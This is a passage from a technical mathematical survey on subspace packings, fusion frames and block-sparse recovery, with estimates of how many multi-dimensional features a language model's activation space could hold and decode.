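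Nor can the number of subspaces grow much faster than this argument shows. Picking one unit vector from each subspace gives a set of lines whose cosines are at most μ, so every upper limit for lines is also one for subspaces. Bachoc, Ben-Haim and Litsyn, in *Bounds for Codes in Products of Spaces, Grassmann and Stiefel Manifolds*, collect the best limits for large d in terms of the rate, (1/d) ln n. If the lines are at least an angle θ apart, the highest achievable rate is at least −ln sin θ, and a limit published by Kabatyanskii and Levenshtein in 1978 is

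(1 + t) ln(1 + t) − t ln t, with t = (1/sin θ − 1)/2.

For μ = 0.1 these two rates are 0.0050 and 0.0176, so the true exponent is uncertain by a factor of about 3.5. Refining the net in the random argument gives the same lower rate for subspaces of any fixed dimension r, and the upper rate does not depend on r either.

### The overlap of a typical pair

A learned set of features may be less well arranged than these packings, so random subspaces are a natural comparison. The average of a randomly oriented projection has no preferred direction, so it is a multiple of the identity. Since its trace is r, it equals (r/d)I. The mean squared overlap with any fixed r-dimensional subspace is then r²/d and the mean squared cosine is r/d, so random subspaces are at the overlap threshold on average.

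Individual pairs tend to be closer to this average when r is larger. Bodmann proved that when r grows in proportion to d, the squared overlaps of all pairs are close to r²/d with probability approaching one exponentially fast in d, provided that ln n is at most a small fraction of d and r/d is not too large. When r is much smaller than d, the r² entries of V_iᵀV_j are nearly independent, and the standard deviation of the squared overlap is about √2/r times its mean. This is 71% of the mean for planes, whose overlaps therefore don't concentrate around it, and 1.4% for subspaces of dimension 100.

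Even when the sum of the squared cosines is predictable, the cosines themselves are spread out. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal Angles Between Random Subspaces and Polynomials in Two Free Projections*, derived their distribution in the limit where r/d approaches a constant. For two subspaces of equal dimension with r at most d/2, the squared cosines range from 0 to

4(r/d)(1 − r/d).

The largest cosine for a typical pair of subspaces is therefore near 2√(r/d), twice the root-mean-square value, when r is large but still much smaller than d. At r = d/2, the angles are spread uniformly from 0° to 90°.

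Two random planes are a little better than this limit suggests. In 4,096 dimensions their cosines average about 0.028 and 0.008, so the larger is typically 1.25 times the threshold. But in a large collection, the worst pair matters too.

Calderbank and colleagues bounded this worst pair for real subspaces whose dimension grows in proportion to d. If the number of subspaces grows no faster than some power of d, then with a probability approaching one

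μ² is at most about â × r/d,

where the multiplier â depends on r/d. It is about 5.36 when r/d is very small and falls to 2 as r/d approaches one half. Random subspaces thus have a block coherence of at most about 2.3 times the threshold. This is hardly worse than a typical pair, for which Aubrun's limit gives a multiplier of 4 falling to 2. The worst pair is so close to the typical one because the chance of an unusually large cosine falls exponentially with d, and polynomially many pairs cannot make up for that. In simulations with d = 1,000 and (d/r)² subspaces, Calderbank and colleagues found the bound to be fairly tight.

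The result does not extend to planes in a high-dimensional space, where r stays at 2. For 4.2 million random planes in 4,096 dimensions, the density for r = 2 gives a largest cosine of about 0.125, which is 5.7 times the threshold. The algebraic arrangement has the same number of planes, but none of its cosines exceeds 0.0221.

### Counting by chordal distance

Most of the published work on large packings uses chordal distance, which suits a problem in wireless communication. A transmitter with r antennas sends r numbers in each of d time slots, so the transmitted signal is a d × r matrix. If the channel mixes the columns in an unknown way, the receiver can recover only the subspace they span, so the message has to be encoded in the choice of subspace. *Analog Subspace Coding* (2019) recounts that Shannon studied the case of lines and that later authors derived limits for subspaces of fixed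 dimension as d grows.

The simplex and orthoplex bounds are of little help with very large collections of subspaces. They treat each subspace as a point that could lie anywhere on a sphere in (d − 1)(d + 2)/2 dimensions, but the subspaces occupy only a tiny part of that sphere, because r(d − r) numbers are enough to specify one. For planes in 4,096 dimensions, the sphere is in 8.4 million dimensions, but each plane has only 8,188 parameters.

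Barg and Nogin, in *A Bound on Grassmannian Codes*, restate the limits they had published in 2002, which measure volume within the set of subspaces itself. For fixed r and large d, the share of all subspaces within chordal distance δ of a given one is (δ/√r)^(dr + o(d)), where o(d) stands for a term that becomes negligible next to d. Choosing subspaces one at a time shows that the highest possible rate R satisfies

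R ≥ −r ln(δ/√r).

For an upper limit, they draw a ball around each subspace that reaches half the angular distance to its nearest neighbour on the surrounding sphere. These balls cannot overlap, so their total volume is at most the whole space. Coding theorists call this a Hamming bound, and here it gives

R ≤ −r ln √(1 − √(1 − δ²/(2r))).

Bachoc's *Linear programming bounds for codes in Grassmannian spaces* followed a different approach, due to Philippe Delsarte. It looks for a polynomial in the squared cosines that is never positive at the permitted distances and whose sum over all pairs in any collection has a guaranteed minimum. Comparing the two facts limits the size of the collection. The resulting rate limit is

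R ≤ r[(1 + t) ln(1 + t) − t ln t], with t = (r/2)(√r/δ − 1).

For planes, this improves on the Hamming bound only when δ is above 0.74.

Barg and Nogin then returned to volumes and enlarged the balls until they overlapped. They gave each ball a density that decreases away from its centre, in such a way that the densities at any one point never add up to more than one. This idea goes back to Blichfeldt, and it leads to

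R ≤ −r ln √(1 − √(1 − δ²/r)).

For planes, the new limit is the stronger one up to δ = 1.37, close to the maximum of √2.

Bachoc and colleagues found a better limit with a simpler idea. They joined the r vectors of an orthonormal basis into a single vector with rd entries and divided it by √r to give it length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is the average of r inner products between basis vectors, so it is at most the square root of the mean squared cosine. Subspaces that are far apart therefore become points that are far apart on a sphere in rd dimensions, and known limits for points on a sphere apply. For planes, rd is 8,192, almost the same as the number of parameters needed to specify a plane. This method does not preserve distances exactly, but the space is no longer far too large for the subspaces.

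If sin θ = δ/√r, the new limit is r times the rate limit for lines at angle θ. When θ is below about 63°, a refinement puts it 0.0686r below the limit from Barg and Nogin. Bachoc and colleagues improved the rate limit further, by at most 0.016r, by mapping each subspace to r lines.

The next table applies these formulas to planes with δ² = 1.5. The mean squared cosine of their principal angles is then 1/4, as when both angles are 60°.

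| Result | Limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| Barg and Nogin, volume bound from 2002 | at least 0.288 |
| Barg and Nogin, Hamming bound from 2002 | at most 1.563 |
| Bachoc, linear programming | at most 0.910 |
| Barg and Nogin, overlapping balls | at most 0.693 |
| Bachoc and colleagues, sphere in rd dimensions | at most 0.556 |
| Bachoc and colleagues, r separate lines | at most 0.553 |

At a width of 4,096, these rates imply that the largest number of planes is between 10⁵¹² and 10⁹⁸⁴. The upper bounds improved a great deal within a few years, but the lower bound did not change.

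These formulas are all asymptotic, but other work covers finite widths. Henkel's *Sphere packing bounds in the Grassmann and Stiefel manifolds* (2005) uses curvature estimates to bound the volumes in complex spaces. For every d and r, there are n subspaces whose pairwise geodesic distances are all at least n^(−1/D), where D = 2r(d − r) is the number of real parameters that specify a complex subspace. At a fixed rate, Henkel's volume estimate has the same limit as Barg and Nogin's lower bound for chordal distance.

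Dai, Liu and Rider, in *Quantization Bounds on Grassmann Manifolds and Applications to MIMO Communications*, derived a formula for the volume of a ball that covers any d and r and is accurate for small distances. They point out that the asymptotic formula can be badly wrong when r is comparable to d. If r equals d, there is only one subspace, so every ball fills the whole space, but the asymptotic formula gives a volume far below 1 for small δ. For planes, their leading term simplifies to (δ²/2)^(d − 2), while the asymptotic formula gives (δ²/2)^d. With δ = 0.5, the two differ by a factor of 64 at every width, which is negligible next to numbers with hundreds of digits.

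### Why chordal counts are so much larger

In all the chordal formulas except the linear programming bound, the subspace dimension r multiplies the whole rate. So if N lines fit at a given mean squared cosine, roughly N² planes fit at the same value. But under block coherence, increasing the subspace dimension lowers the number guaranteed to fit.

A chordal packing excludes a much smaller share of the possible subspaces around each of its members than a packing with limited block coherence does. Two subspaces are close in chordal distance only if they nearly coincide in all r directions at once, which is very unlikely for random subspaces and becomes more so as r grows. But they violate a limit on block coherence if they nearly coincide in any one direction, and a larger r gives more directions in which this can happen.

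For planes at a chordal distance of 1, Barg and Nogin's lower bound gives a rate of ln 2, or 0.693, so about 2^d planes can be that far apart. Two planes at this distance can share a direction, like A and B in the four-dimensional example, or have two angles of 45°, like A and C. If all cosines had to be at most 0.707, as for A and C, the bound for lines at 45° would limit the rate to 0.545, or about 2^(0.79d) planes. A packing of about 2^d planes must therefore contain pairs with a larger cosine than A and C.

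Chordal distance guarantees that two subspaces share no direction only when δ² exceeds r − 1, because one shared direction contributes 1 to the squared overlap. In general, it guarantees only that μ² is at most r − δ². To guarantee that no cosine between planes exceeds 0.1, δ² would have to be at least 1.99, out of a maximum of 2. The large chordal counts are therefore no evidence that features can be told apart when several other parts of a network read them separately.

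The same problem arises in wireless codes. Álvarez-Vizoso, Beltrán and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical characterization of the chordal product determinant of Grassmannian codes*, study the product of the squared sines of the principal angles, which is zero whenever two subspaces share a direction. When noise is low, the probability of confusing two codewords is inversely proportional to a power of this product, so one small angle makes confusion more likely even if the others are large.

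For random complex subspaces, Álvarez-Vizoso and colleagues derived the exact distribution of the product. The chance that it is below a small value p falls like p^(d − 1) for lines and like p^(d − 3) for planes. As in the random-subspace proof, the extra dimension changes the exponent by a constant instead of multiplying it. For 512 planes in ten complex dimensions, choosing planes one at a time guarantees a smallest product of 0.213. A numerical search reached 0.396. No squared sine exceeds 1, so the planes it found have a block coherence of at most 0.78. The overlap threshold for the same dimensions is 0.45.

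## Fusion frames and the total overlap of a collection, 2004 to 2019

The packing bounds limit how far apart the closest pair of subspaces in a collection can be. Fusion frame theory grew out of the problem of processing a signal in separate pieces and then combining the results. It gives an exact limit on the total overlap of all pairs.

### Frames of subspaces

A frame is a set of vectors f₁, f₂, … that does the work of a basis but may have more members than the space has dimensions. By definition, there are positive constants A and B such that every vector x satisfies

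A‖x‖² ≤ Σ (x·f_i)² ≤ B‖x‖².

Because A is positive, the numbers x·f_i determine x. In 2004, Casazza and Kutyniok, in *Frames of subspaces*, looked for a way to build a large frame out of smaller ones that each cover only part of the space. The parts turn out to need a condition of the same form, with projections in place of inner products:

A‖x‖² ≤ Σ ‖P_i x‖² ≤ B‖x‖².

Each term may also have a positive weight. If the subspaces satisfy this condition and each has a frame with bounds between a and b, then the vectors from all these frames together form a frame for the whole space, with bounds aA and bB. In a finite-dimensional space, any collection that spans the space satisfies the condition for some A and B, so the important property is how close A and B are.

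The name "fusion frame" came later. *Fusion Frames*, a 2013 survey by Casazza and Kutyniok, describes uses in networks of cheap sensors that can communicate only with their neighbours, in computations too large for one processor, and in data sent as packets that may get lost. In each case, each local unit handles one projection P_i x, and a central unit combines the projections.

To combine them, the central unit uses the fusion frame operator S = P₁ + … + P_n. The best constants A and B are its smallest and largest eigenvalues. Since A is positive, S has an inverse, and

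x = S⁻¹(P₁x + … + P_nx).

A fusion frame is tight if A = B, which means that S is A times the identity. Taking the trace of both sides gives A = nr/d, so adding the projections of x and multiplying the sum by d/(nr) recovers x.

For a fusion frame that is not tight, the central unit can recover x without inverting S by repeatedly correcting an estimate. It starts from zero and at each step adds 2/(A + B) times S applied to the remaining error. It can compute this correction because it already has Sx. Each step multiplies the error by at most (B − A)/(B + A). In three dimensions, for example, the plane of e₁ and e₂ and the plane of e₂ and e₃ give an S with eigenvalues 1, 2 and 1, so each step reduces the error to a third or less. No choice of positive weights makes this pair tight, because e₂ lies in both planes and its eigenvalue is the sum of the two weights, while the eigenvalues of e₁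 and e₃ are one weight each.

### The floor on total overlap

The trace of S² is the sum of tr(P_iP_j) over all ordered pairs, including each subspace paired with itself. It is also the sum of the squared eigenvalues of S. The d eigenvalues add up to nr, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so

tr(S²) ≥ (nr)²/d.

Each of the n subspaces contributes r through its pairing with itself. Subtracting these terms leaves

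sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs ≥ nr(nr − d)/d.

Equality holds exactly when all the eigenvalues are equal, that is, when the subspaces form a tight fusion frame. Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives a lower bound on the average squared overlap. The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so it obeys the same bound, which is the simplex bound. Fickus and colleagues derive it this way, without using Rankin's result about points on a sphere.

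The floor on total overlap depends on n and r only through their product, so in 4,096 dimensions it is about 77,700 for both 10,000 planes and 20,000 separate lines. Grouping directions into planes changes only where the overlap falls. The two basis vectors of a plane are orthogonal, so all the overlap is between different planes. With this many planes, that raises the average squared cosine between basis vectors by only one part in 20,000. But each unit vector in one plane overlaps with both basis vectors of another, so its average squared projection is twice that squared cosine. This doubling accounts for the floor of 0.0197 on block coherence.

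The lower bound on total overlap is easy to reach, unlike the simplex bound. Casazza and Kutyniok report in their survey that when r divides d, tight fusion frames exist for every n from d/r upwards, so in 4,096 dimensions any number of planes from 2,048 up can form one. When r does not divide d, slightly more subspaces are necessary. For example, a tight collection of ten-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions has at least 411 members. They also report that if the weights of the subspaces can vary while the trace of S stays fixed, every local minimum of tr(S²) is a tight fusion frame, so a search that lowers the total overlap step by step cannot get stuck at a worse local minimum.

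In a tight fusion frame, each subspace has the same total overlap with all the others, r(nr/d − 1), but the overlap between individual pairs can vary widely. For example, a collection can consist of five copies of the same 2,048 orthogonal planes. The projections add up to five times the identity, so the total overlap of these 10,240 planes is as small as possible, yet every plane coincides with four others. If 20 randomly chosen features are active, the root-mean-square interference is 0.086, the same as if every pair met the block Welch bound. Nearly every reading would have an error of about this size if the overlap were spread evenly, whereas with the copies more than 99% of readings have no error and the rest contain a second feature at full strength.

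### Features that are active more often

Some features are active much more often than others. Suppose feature i is active with probability p_i, independently of the rest, and its values have length 1 and no preferred direction. Then the mean squared interference in a projection readout of feature i is the sum of p_j tr(P_iP_j)/r over all other features j.

The weights in the theory can represent these probabilities. If the weighted sum Σ p_jP_j is c times the identity, then c = (r/d) Σ p_j, and the mean squared interference for feature i is exactly c − p_i. Frequent features therefore receive less interference than rare ones. Bachoc and Ehler state a weighted form of the total-overlap bound, which implies that this arrangement also minimises the sum of p_ip_j tr(P_iP_j) over all pairs, a measure of the interference between active features.

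No such arrangement exists if some p_i is larger than c, because interference cannot be negative. The survey by Casazza and Kutyniok shows that the minimum in this case is also known: the most frequent features get subspaces orthogonal to everything else, and the remaining features form a weighted tight fusion frame in the dimensions left over, provided that one exists. With 10,000 planes in 4,096 dimensions, each active 0.2% of the time, about 20 are active at once and c is 0.0098. A plane active more than about 1% of the time would then get two dimensions of its own. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, some features also got a dimension each, but these were the more important features, not the more frequent ones.

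This calculation leaves out errors in reading inactive features. If a network must also avoid false detections, interference with rare features matters more, and the best arrangement changes.

### Noise and lost subspaces

Kutyniok, Pezeshki and colleagues (2007), in *Robust Dimension Reduction, Fusion Frames, and Grassmannian Packings*, studied how well a receiver can estimate a random vector x from noisy projections P_i x + n_i. Let the signal have variance τ² in every direction and the noise variance σ², with independent noise for each subspace. The mean squared error of the best linear estimate is

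Σ 1/(1/τ² + λ_k/σ²),

where λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of S. They again add up to nr. Raising a small eigenvalue reduces the error more than raising a large one by the same amount, so the error is smallest when all of them are equal. The best fusion frame is therefore tight, and its error is dσ²τ²/(σ² + τ²nr/d).

Kutyniok and colleagues state the theorem for a signal with any known covariance, but it can fail when the signal is stronger in some directions than in others, because measuring the strong directions more often can then work better than treating all directions alike. The later survey restates the theorem only for signals that are equally strong in every direction.

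They then asked what happens if some of the projections never arrive and the receiver keeps using the same estimator, with zeros in place of the missing data. With α = τ²/(σ² + τ²nr/d), losing one subspace of a tight fusion frame adds α²(τ² + σ²) times its dimension to the error. Subspaces of equal dimension therefore make the worst single loss as small as possible. Losing two subspaces of dimension r adds

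2α²(τ² + σ²)r + 2α²τ² × (their squared overlap).

The overlap matters because the estimator relies on both subspaces for the directions they share. Protecting against the loss of any pair requires minimizing the largest squared overlap, which is the packing problem for chordal distance. Kutyniok and colleagues proved that a fusion frame with equal dimensions and equal chordal distances is tight exactly when it meets the simplex bound. A tight fusion frame of this kind also protects best against the loss of three or more subspaces.

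One of their examples has nine planes in six dimensions, with all principal angles between them equal to 60°. If signal and noise both have variance 1, the receiver's error is 1.5, compared with 6 without data. The error rises to 1.75 when one plane is lost and to 2.06 when two are. If the two lost planes had coincided, the error would have been 2.25.

Bodmann had earlier considered the largest error over all signals instead of the mean. Equi-isoclinic subspaces give the best protection against two losses by that criterion. The relevant measure of overlap therefore depends on whether the mean or worst-case error is used, as it does in a projection readout.

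### Measurements and features

The overlap calculation applies to any collection of subspaces, including the features of a language model. The estimation results do not carry over, because every subspace of a fusion frame supplies a measurement of the same vector x. Each additional measurement reduces the error, which is why nr/d appears in the denominator. A transformer layer already has the whole activation vector h and has to read the value of one feature from it, so additional features interfere with the reading.

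Rebuilding h from its projections doesn't reveal which features are active, either. Take three unit vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ at 120° to one another in a plane, and let only the first feature be active, so that h = v₁. The projections add up to 3/2 times h, and the reconstruction formula splits h into

(2/3)v₁ − (1/3)v₂ − (1/3)v₃.

This equals v₁, since the three vectors add up to zero, but it assigns nonzero values to two inactive features. To find the right answer, a method has to use the fact that few features are active, as sparse recovery does.

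### Three planes built by hand

The same three vectors, (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), lead to an optimal packing of planes. Multiplying each coordinate by the 2 × 2 identity matrix turns each vector into a 4 × 2 matrix whose columns form a basis for a plane in four dimensions.

| Plane | First basis vector | Second basis vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−1/2, 0, √3/2, 0) | (0, −1/2, 0, √3/2) |
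| 3 | (−1/2, 0, −√3/2, 0) | (0, −1/2, 0, −√3/2) |

For every pair of planes, the matrix of inner products V_iᵀV_j is −1/2 times the identity, so both principal angles are 60° and the block coherence μ is 1/2. The block Welch bound for three planes in four dimensions is μ² ≥ (6 − 4)/(4 × 2) = 1/4, so no arrangement has a smaller μ. The three projections add up to 3/2 times the identity, and the squared overlaps over the six ordered pairs add up to 3, the minimum possible total.

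King (2019), in *Constructing Subspace Packings from Other Packings*, traces constructions of this kind back to Lemmens and Seidel and proves which properties they preserve. The new collection is tight exactly when the original is, and the same holds for having equal chordal distances and for being equi-isoclinic. The original collection can consist of subspaces instead of lines.

However, optimality can be lost if the original lines meet only the orthoplex bound. For example, the best four lines in a plane give four planes with a block coherence of 0.707, although 0.577 is possible. Reaching 0.577 from lines requires starting with complex lines.

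### Planes from complex lines

A complex number a + bi acts on the plane as the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, −b) and (b, a), which rotates every vector and scales it by √(a² + b²). Replacing each entry of a complex unit vector with its matrix turns a line in k complex dimensions into a plane in 2k real dimensions. If two complex unit vectors have inner product c, the matrix V_iᵀV_j for the corresponding planes is a rotation multiplied by |c|, so both principal angles have cosine |c|. When the entries are real, b is zero and this reduces to the construction with the identity matrix.

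Let ω be the complex number that rotates the plane by 120°, and consider four unit vectors in two complex dimensions:

(1, 0), (1, √2)/√3, (1, √2ω)/√3, (1, √2ω²)/√3.

Every pair of vectors has an inner product of size 1/√3, about 0.577, so the vectors give four planes in four dimensions that meet the block Welch bound.

Gerzon's bound limits the number of equiangular lines in k real dimensions to k(k + 1)/2, the number of free entries in a real symmetric k × k matrix, so two dimensions have room for only three. A complex projection matrix equals its own transpose with the sign of every imaginary part reversed, and a k × k matrix of this kind has k² free real numbers. The largest possible number of equiangular lines rises accordingly for complex lines, from 3 to 4 in two dimensions and from 6 to 9 in three.

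The nine planes of Kutyniok and colleagues come from nine such lines in three complex dimensions. Each line contains a vector with one entry equal to 0, one equal to 1, and one equal to −1, −ω or −ω². The three positions for the zero and the three choices among −1, −ω and −ω² give the nine lines. When the vectors are scaled to length 1, any two have an inner product of size 1/2. Nine real lines in three dimensions would overlap more, because the orthoplex bound requires some pair among more than six lines to have a cosine of at least 0.577.

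In a language model with a width of 4,096 dimensions, using complex lines instead of real ones could roughly double the number of planes. At most 2.1 million planes that come from real lines can have a block coherence below the overlap threshold. With complex lines the limit is 2,048², or about 4.2 million, but reaching it would take a maximal set of equiangular lines in 2,048 complex dimensions. Bodmann and Haas wrote in 2016 that numerical searches suggested such sets exist in many dimensions, but that rigorous proofs covered only low dimensions.

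Some collections that meet the block Welch bound do not come from lines in this way. In 2017, Fickus and colleagues described it as an open question whether r must divide d whenever subspaces meet the bound. It need not, because the five equi-isoclinic planes in five dimensions that Iverson and O. mention meet the bound, and 2 does not divide 5. Their common cosine is 1/2, so μ² = 1/4, which equals the lower bound of (10 − 5)/(5 × 4).

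### Subspaces of different dimensions

Bachoc and Ehler's limit for mixed dimensions is based on the same total-overlap bound, whose derivation does not require equal dimensions. Replacing nr with m, the sum of all the subspace dimensions, gives a lower bound of m(m − d)/d on the total overlap, and equality again holds exactly for tight fusion frames. A mixture of 10,000 lines and 5,000 planes in 4,096 dimensions therefore has the same lower bound as 10,000 planes, about 77,700.

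Comparing individual pairs is harder. The squared overlap of two lines is at most 1, while that of two ten-dimensional subspaces can be as large as 10, so the largest subspaces tend to determine the worst pair. Casazza, Haas and colleagues (2019), in *A notion of optimal packings of subspaces with mixed-rank and solutions*, correct for this by scaling the trace-free part of every projection to length 1. All subspaces then become points on the same sphere, whatever their dimension, and the inner product of two of these points is

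(d / √(r_i r_j (d − r_i)(d − r_j))) × (tr(P_iP_j) − r_i r_j/d).

The quantity r_i r_j/d is the average squared overlap of two random subspaces with these dimensions. The formula measures how far a pair's overlap is above or below chance, and an optimal packing makes the largest value as small as possible. Casazza and colleagues proved that optimal packings with at least d members span the space, so they are fusion frames. Rankin's result again implies that some pair in any collection of more than d(d + 1)/2 subspaces overlaps at least as much as chance.

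When feature i is read out by projection, a feature j with length 1 and no preferred direction adds tr(P_iP_j)/r_j to the mean squared interference. At the chance level this equals r_i/d, so for a fixed d it depends only on the dimension of feature i. With 20 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square interference is about 0.10 for a plane and 0.22 for a ten-dimensional feature, although the error in each coordinate is the same.

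One of the optimal packings Casazza and colleagues constructed consists of 16 lines and 128 six-dimensional subspaces in 16 dimensions. It uses nine orthonormal bases in which any two vectors from different bases have a squared inner product of 1/16. Each vector of one basis spans one of the lines. In each of the other eight bases, a combinatorial design selects 16 sets of six vectors such that any two sets share exactly two vectors. Subspaces from different bases overlap exactly as much as random subspaces do on average, and subspaces from the same basis overlap slightly less. The collection has 144 members, more than d(d + 1)/2 = 136, so no other collection with the same dimensions does better by this measure.

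As a way of storing features, it would fail, because two six-dimensional subspaces from the same basis share an entire plane.

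## Telling apart several active subspaces, 2009 to 2013

An activation vector is the sum of everything its active features contribute, and two different sets of features can have the same sum even when no two of their subspaces are close. This can already happen in eight dimensions. Write each vector as four pairs of numbers, and let z be any pair. Four mutually orthogonal planes A₁ to A₄ use one position each, so A₁ consists of the vectors (z, 0, 0, 0) and A₂ of the vectors (0, z, 0, 0). Two more planes, B₁ and B₂, consist of the vectors ½(z, z, z, z) and ½(z, z, −z, −z). They are orthogonal to each other and make angles of 60° with all the A planes. But

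(z, 0, 0, 0) + (0, z, 0, 0) = ½(z, z, z, z) + ½(z, z, −z, −z),

so nothing in the vector (z, z, 0, 0) reveals whether the active features are A₁ and A₂ or B₁ and B₂.

Signal processing researchers studying block-sparse recovery worked out when a sum determines its parts. Their results assume a known dictionary, where whoever reads the vector has all the matrices V_i, so they describe the best case for a trained network.

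### When the parts are unique

Eldar and colleagues start from the fact that explanations of h with at most s active features are always unique exactly when any 2s of the subspaces are linearly independent. If h had two such explanations, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2s features that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. The condition requires 2sr to be at most d, so at most 1,024 planes can be active in 4,096 dimensions, and random planes almost surely allow that many.

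Nobody can check every set of 2s subspaces in a large collection, but a condition on block coherence is enough:

s < ½(1 + 1/μ).

Uniqueness follows at once from the independence of any ⌈1/μ⌉ subspaces. Boufounos, Kutyniok and Rauhut (2009), in *Sparse Recovery from Combined Fusion Frame Measurements*, give a proof that yields more. Take any vectors g₁, …, g_n, not all zero, for which Σ V_i g_i = 0, and let G be the sum of their lengths. Multiplying by V_jᵀ shows that g_j equals minus the sum of V_jᵀV_i g_i over all the other features. Each of those terms has length at most μ‖g_i‖, so

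‖g_j‖ ≤ μ(G − ‖g_j‖), which gives ‖g_j‖ ≤ G / (1 + 1/μ).

If s satisfies the condition, any s of these vectors together account for less than half of G, so any 2s of them account for less than all of it. But two different explanations with s features each would differ by a combination with at most 2s nonzero vectors, which would account for all of G. The explanation is therefore unique.

Boufounos and colleagues consider a more general problem, where the reader receives several sums of the same components, each weighted differently. The activation formula is the special case of a single sum with equal weights. Their proof also allows subspaces of different dimensions, so the condition holds for a mixture of lines, planes and higher-dimensional features.

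### Finding the parts

A unique answer can still be hard to find. With 10,000 features there are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 active ones, and finding the sparsest explanation is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known. Eldar and colleagues analyse two practical decoders.

The first, ℓ2/ℓ1 minimisation, looks for the explanation with the smallest total length:

minimise ‖z₁‖ + … + ‖z_n‖ subject to Σ V_i z_i = h.

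This is a convex problem, which standard software can solve. It favours explanations with few active features, but doesn't penalise a feature for using all r of its coordinates. The proof above also shows why this works. Any other explanation of h differs from the true one by vectors g_i that satisfy Σ V_i g_i = 0. Adding them can shorten the s active components by at most the sum of the corresponding ‖g_i‖, which is less than G/2. The remaining g_i add more than G/2 by lengthening components that were zero. The total length therefore rises, so the true explanation is the minimum.

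The second decoder, block orthogonal matching pursuit, finds one feature at a time. It projects h onto every subspace, picks the one with the longest projection, and uses least squares to fit the values of all the features picked so far. It then subtracts the fit from h and repeats on the remainder.

Every pick is correct under the same condition on s. At any step before the end, the remainder is a sum of components from the s active subspaces. Let L be the length of the longest component. The projection onto its subspace has length at least L − (s − 1)μL, while the projection onto an inactive subspace has length at most sμL. The first bound is larger exactly when s is below ½(1 + 1/μ). The remainder is also orthogonal to every subspace already picked, so the method never picks one twice, and it finishes within s steps.

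A simpler version, block matching pursuit, subtracts the latest projection without refitting the earlier ones. Eldar and colleagues prove that, for s active subspaces with overlap at most μ, each step multiplies the squared length of the remainder by at most 1 − (1 − (s − 1)μ)/s. For 23 active planes at the overlap threshold in 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees a reduction of only about 2% per step.

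The decoders share a guarantee but do not perform equally well. Eldar and colleagues found that orthogonal matching pursuit recovered the signal considerably more often than ℓ2/ℓ1 minimisation in simulations with random dictionaries, one with 100 four-dimensional blocks in 40 dimensions and another with 20 eight-dimensional blocks in 80 dimensions.

### How many active features the guarantee covers

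Any collection of more than d(d + 1)/2 subspaces has a block coherence of at least √(r/d), so the guarantee covers at most ½(1 + √(d/r)) active features, or roughly ½√(d/r).

| Feature dimension r | Guaranteed active features, d = 768 | Guaranteed active features, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 32 |
| 2 | 10 | 23 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 |

A billion planes fit in 4,096 dimensions at a block coherence of 0.106, but the guarantee then covers only five active planes. Reducing the collection to 10,000 planes helps little, because the block Welch bound still limits the guarantee to 25 active planes.

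The required width is about 4s²r, so doubling the number of active features quadruples the width. Guaranteeing 50 active planes at the threshold would take more than 19,600 dimensions, far more than the 200 needed for any 100 planes to be independent.

For some collections of subspaces, the number of active features the guarantee covers is within a factor of two of the true limit. Eldar and colleagues construct two groups of d/r mutually orthogonal subspaces whose block coherence is exactly at the threshold. When √(d/r) is a whole number, some vectors can be written as a sum of √(d/r) components from either group, so the active subspaces are ambiguous. Any guarantee that depends only on μ, d and r can therefore cover only about √(d/r) active features. The construction uses complex numbers, and the planes at the start of this section are a small real counterpart. For those planes, μ is 1/2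 and the guarantee covers one active feature, while two can already be ambiguous.

The condition is still in use. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, model language-model activations as a sum of subspace features plus noise and assume s < ½(1 + 1/μ) so that the active features can be recovered. They experiment on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. At Mistral 7B's width of 4,096, the assumption permits at most 23 active planes at a time when the collection of planes is large. A real activation may well contain more features than that, though they might still be readable.

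### Worst-case and typical interference

If 50 planes in 4,096 dimensions hold active features of length 1 and μ is at the threshold, the worst-case limit of (s − 1)μ is 49 × 0.0221, or about 1.08, so the interference could be larger than the feature itself. For random subspaces and independent values, the root-mean-square interference is

√((s − 1)r/d) = √(49 × 2/4,096), or about 0.15.

The worst case can occur in an equi-isoclinic collection, because the other 49 features, whichever they are, can take values whose projections onto feature i all point in the same direction. If the values are independent, this is extremely unlikely. Features that tend to occur together with related values could come closer to the worst case, and the calculation for independent values does not cover them.

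How often would a reader pick the right features in the typical case? Suppose it projects h onto every plane and treats a feature as active if the projection is longer than some threshold t. For a random plane unrelated to the active ones, the probability of a false detection is

(1 − t²/‖h‖²)^((d − 2)/2).

With 50 active features, ‖h‖² is close to 50. At a threshold of t = 0.65, the probability of falsely detecting a random plane is about 3 in 100 million, so the expected number of false detections among 4.2 million such planes is about 0.12. An active plane falls below the threshold less than one time in a thousand. The reader would therefore identify the whole set correctly for about six activation vectors in seven.

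The worst-case guarantee for the same collection is much weaker. The largest cosine between any two of the 4.2 million random planes is about 0.125, which limits the guarantee to four active features. The simple threshold handles 50 most of the time, but the guarantee is lower because it has to cover every combination of features and values.

Boufounos and colleagues prove a typical-case result for active features with random Gaussian values. The probability that ℓ2/ℓ1 minimisation fails decreases exponentially with the subspace dimension r. For suitable weights, the number of active subspaces, s, can grow in proportion to the number of weighted sums the reader receives, while guarantees based on coherence only let s grow with the square root of that number. But the theorem allows the subspaces to coincide, and separating s coinciding subspaces takes at least s different sums. It therefore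 does not apply to a single activation vector, which is only one sum.

### One-step thresholding and average block coherence

Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2009), in *Model Selection*, studied thresholding for single directions. Their method computes the inner product of h with every direction and keeps the directions whose inner products exceed a fixed threshold, so it does not require s in advance. They proved that it finds exactly the right directions for most active sets, with s up to d/(2 ln n), provided that the overlaps are small and the weakest active feature is strong enough.

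In *Group Model Selection Using Marginal Correlations*, Bajwa and Mixon (2012) extended the idea to subspaces. Their method, group thresholding, projects h onto every subspace and keeps the s subspaces with the longest projections. It needs the dictionary and the value of s, but no optimisation or repeated steps.

Their analysis uses block coherence together with a second quantity, the average block coherence:

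ν = the largest value, over all i, of ‖Σ V_iᵀV_j‖ / (n − 1), summed over j ≠ i.

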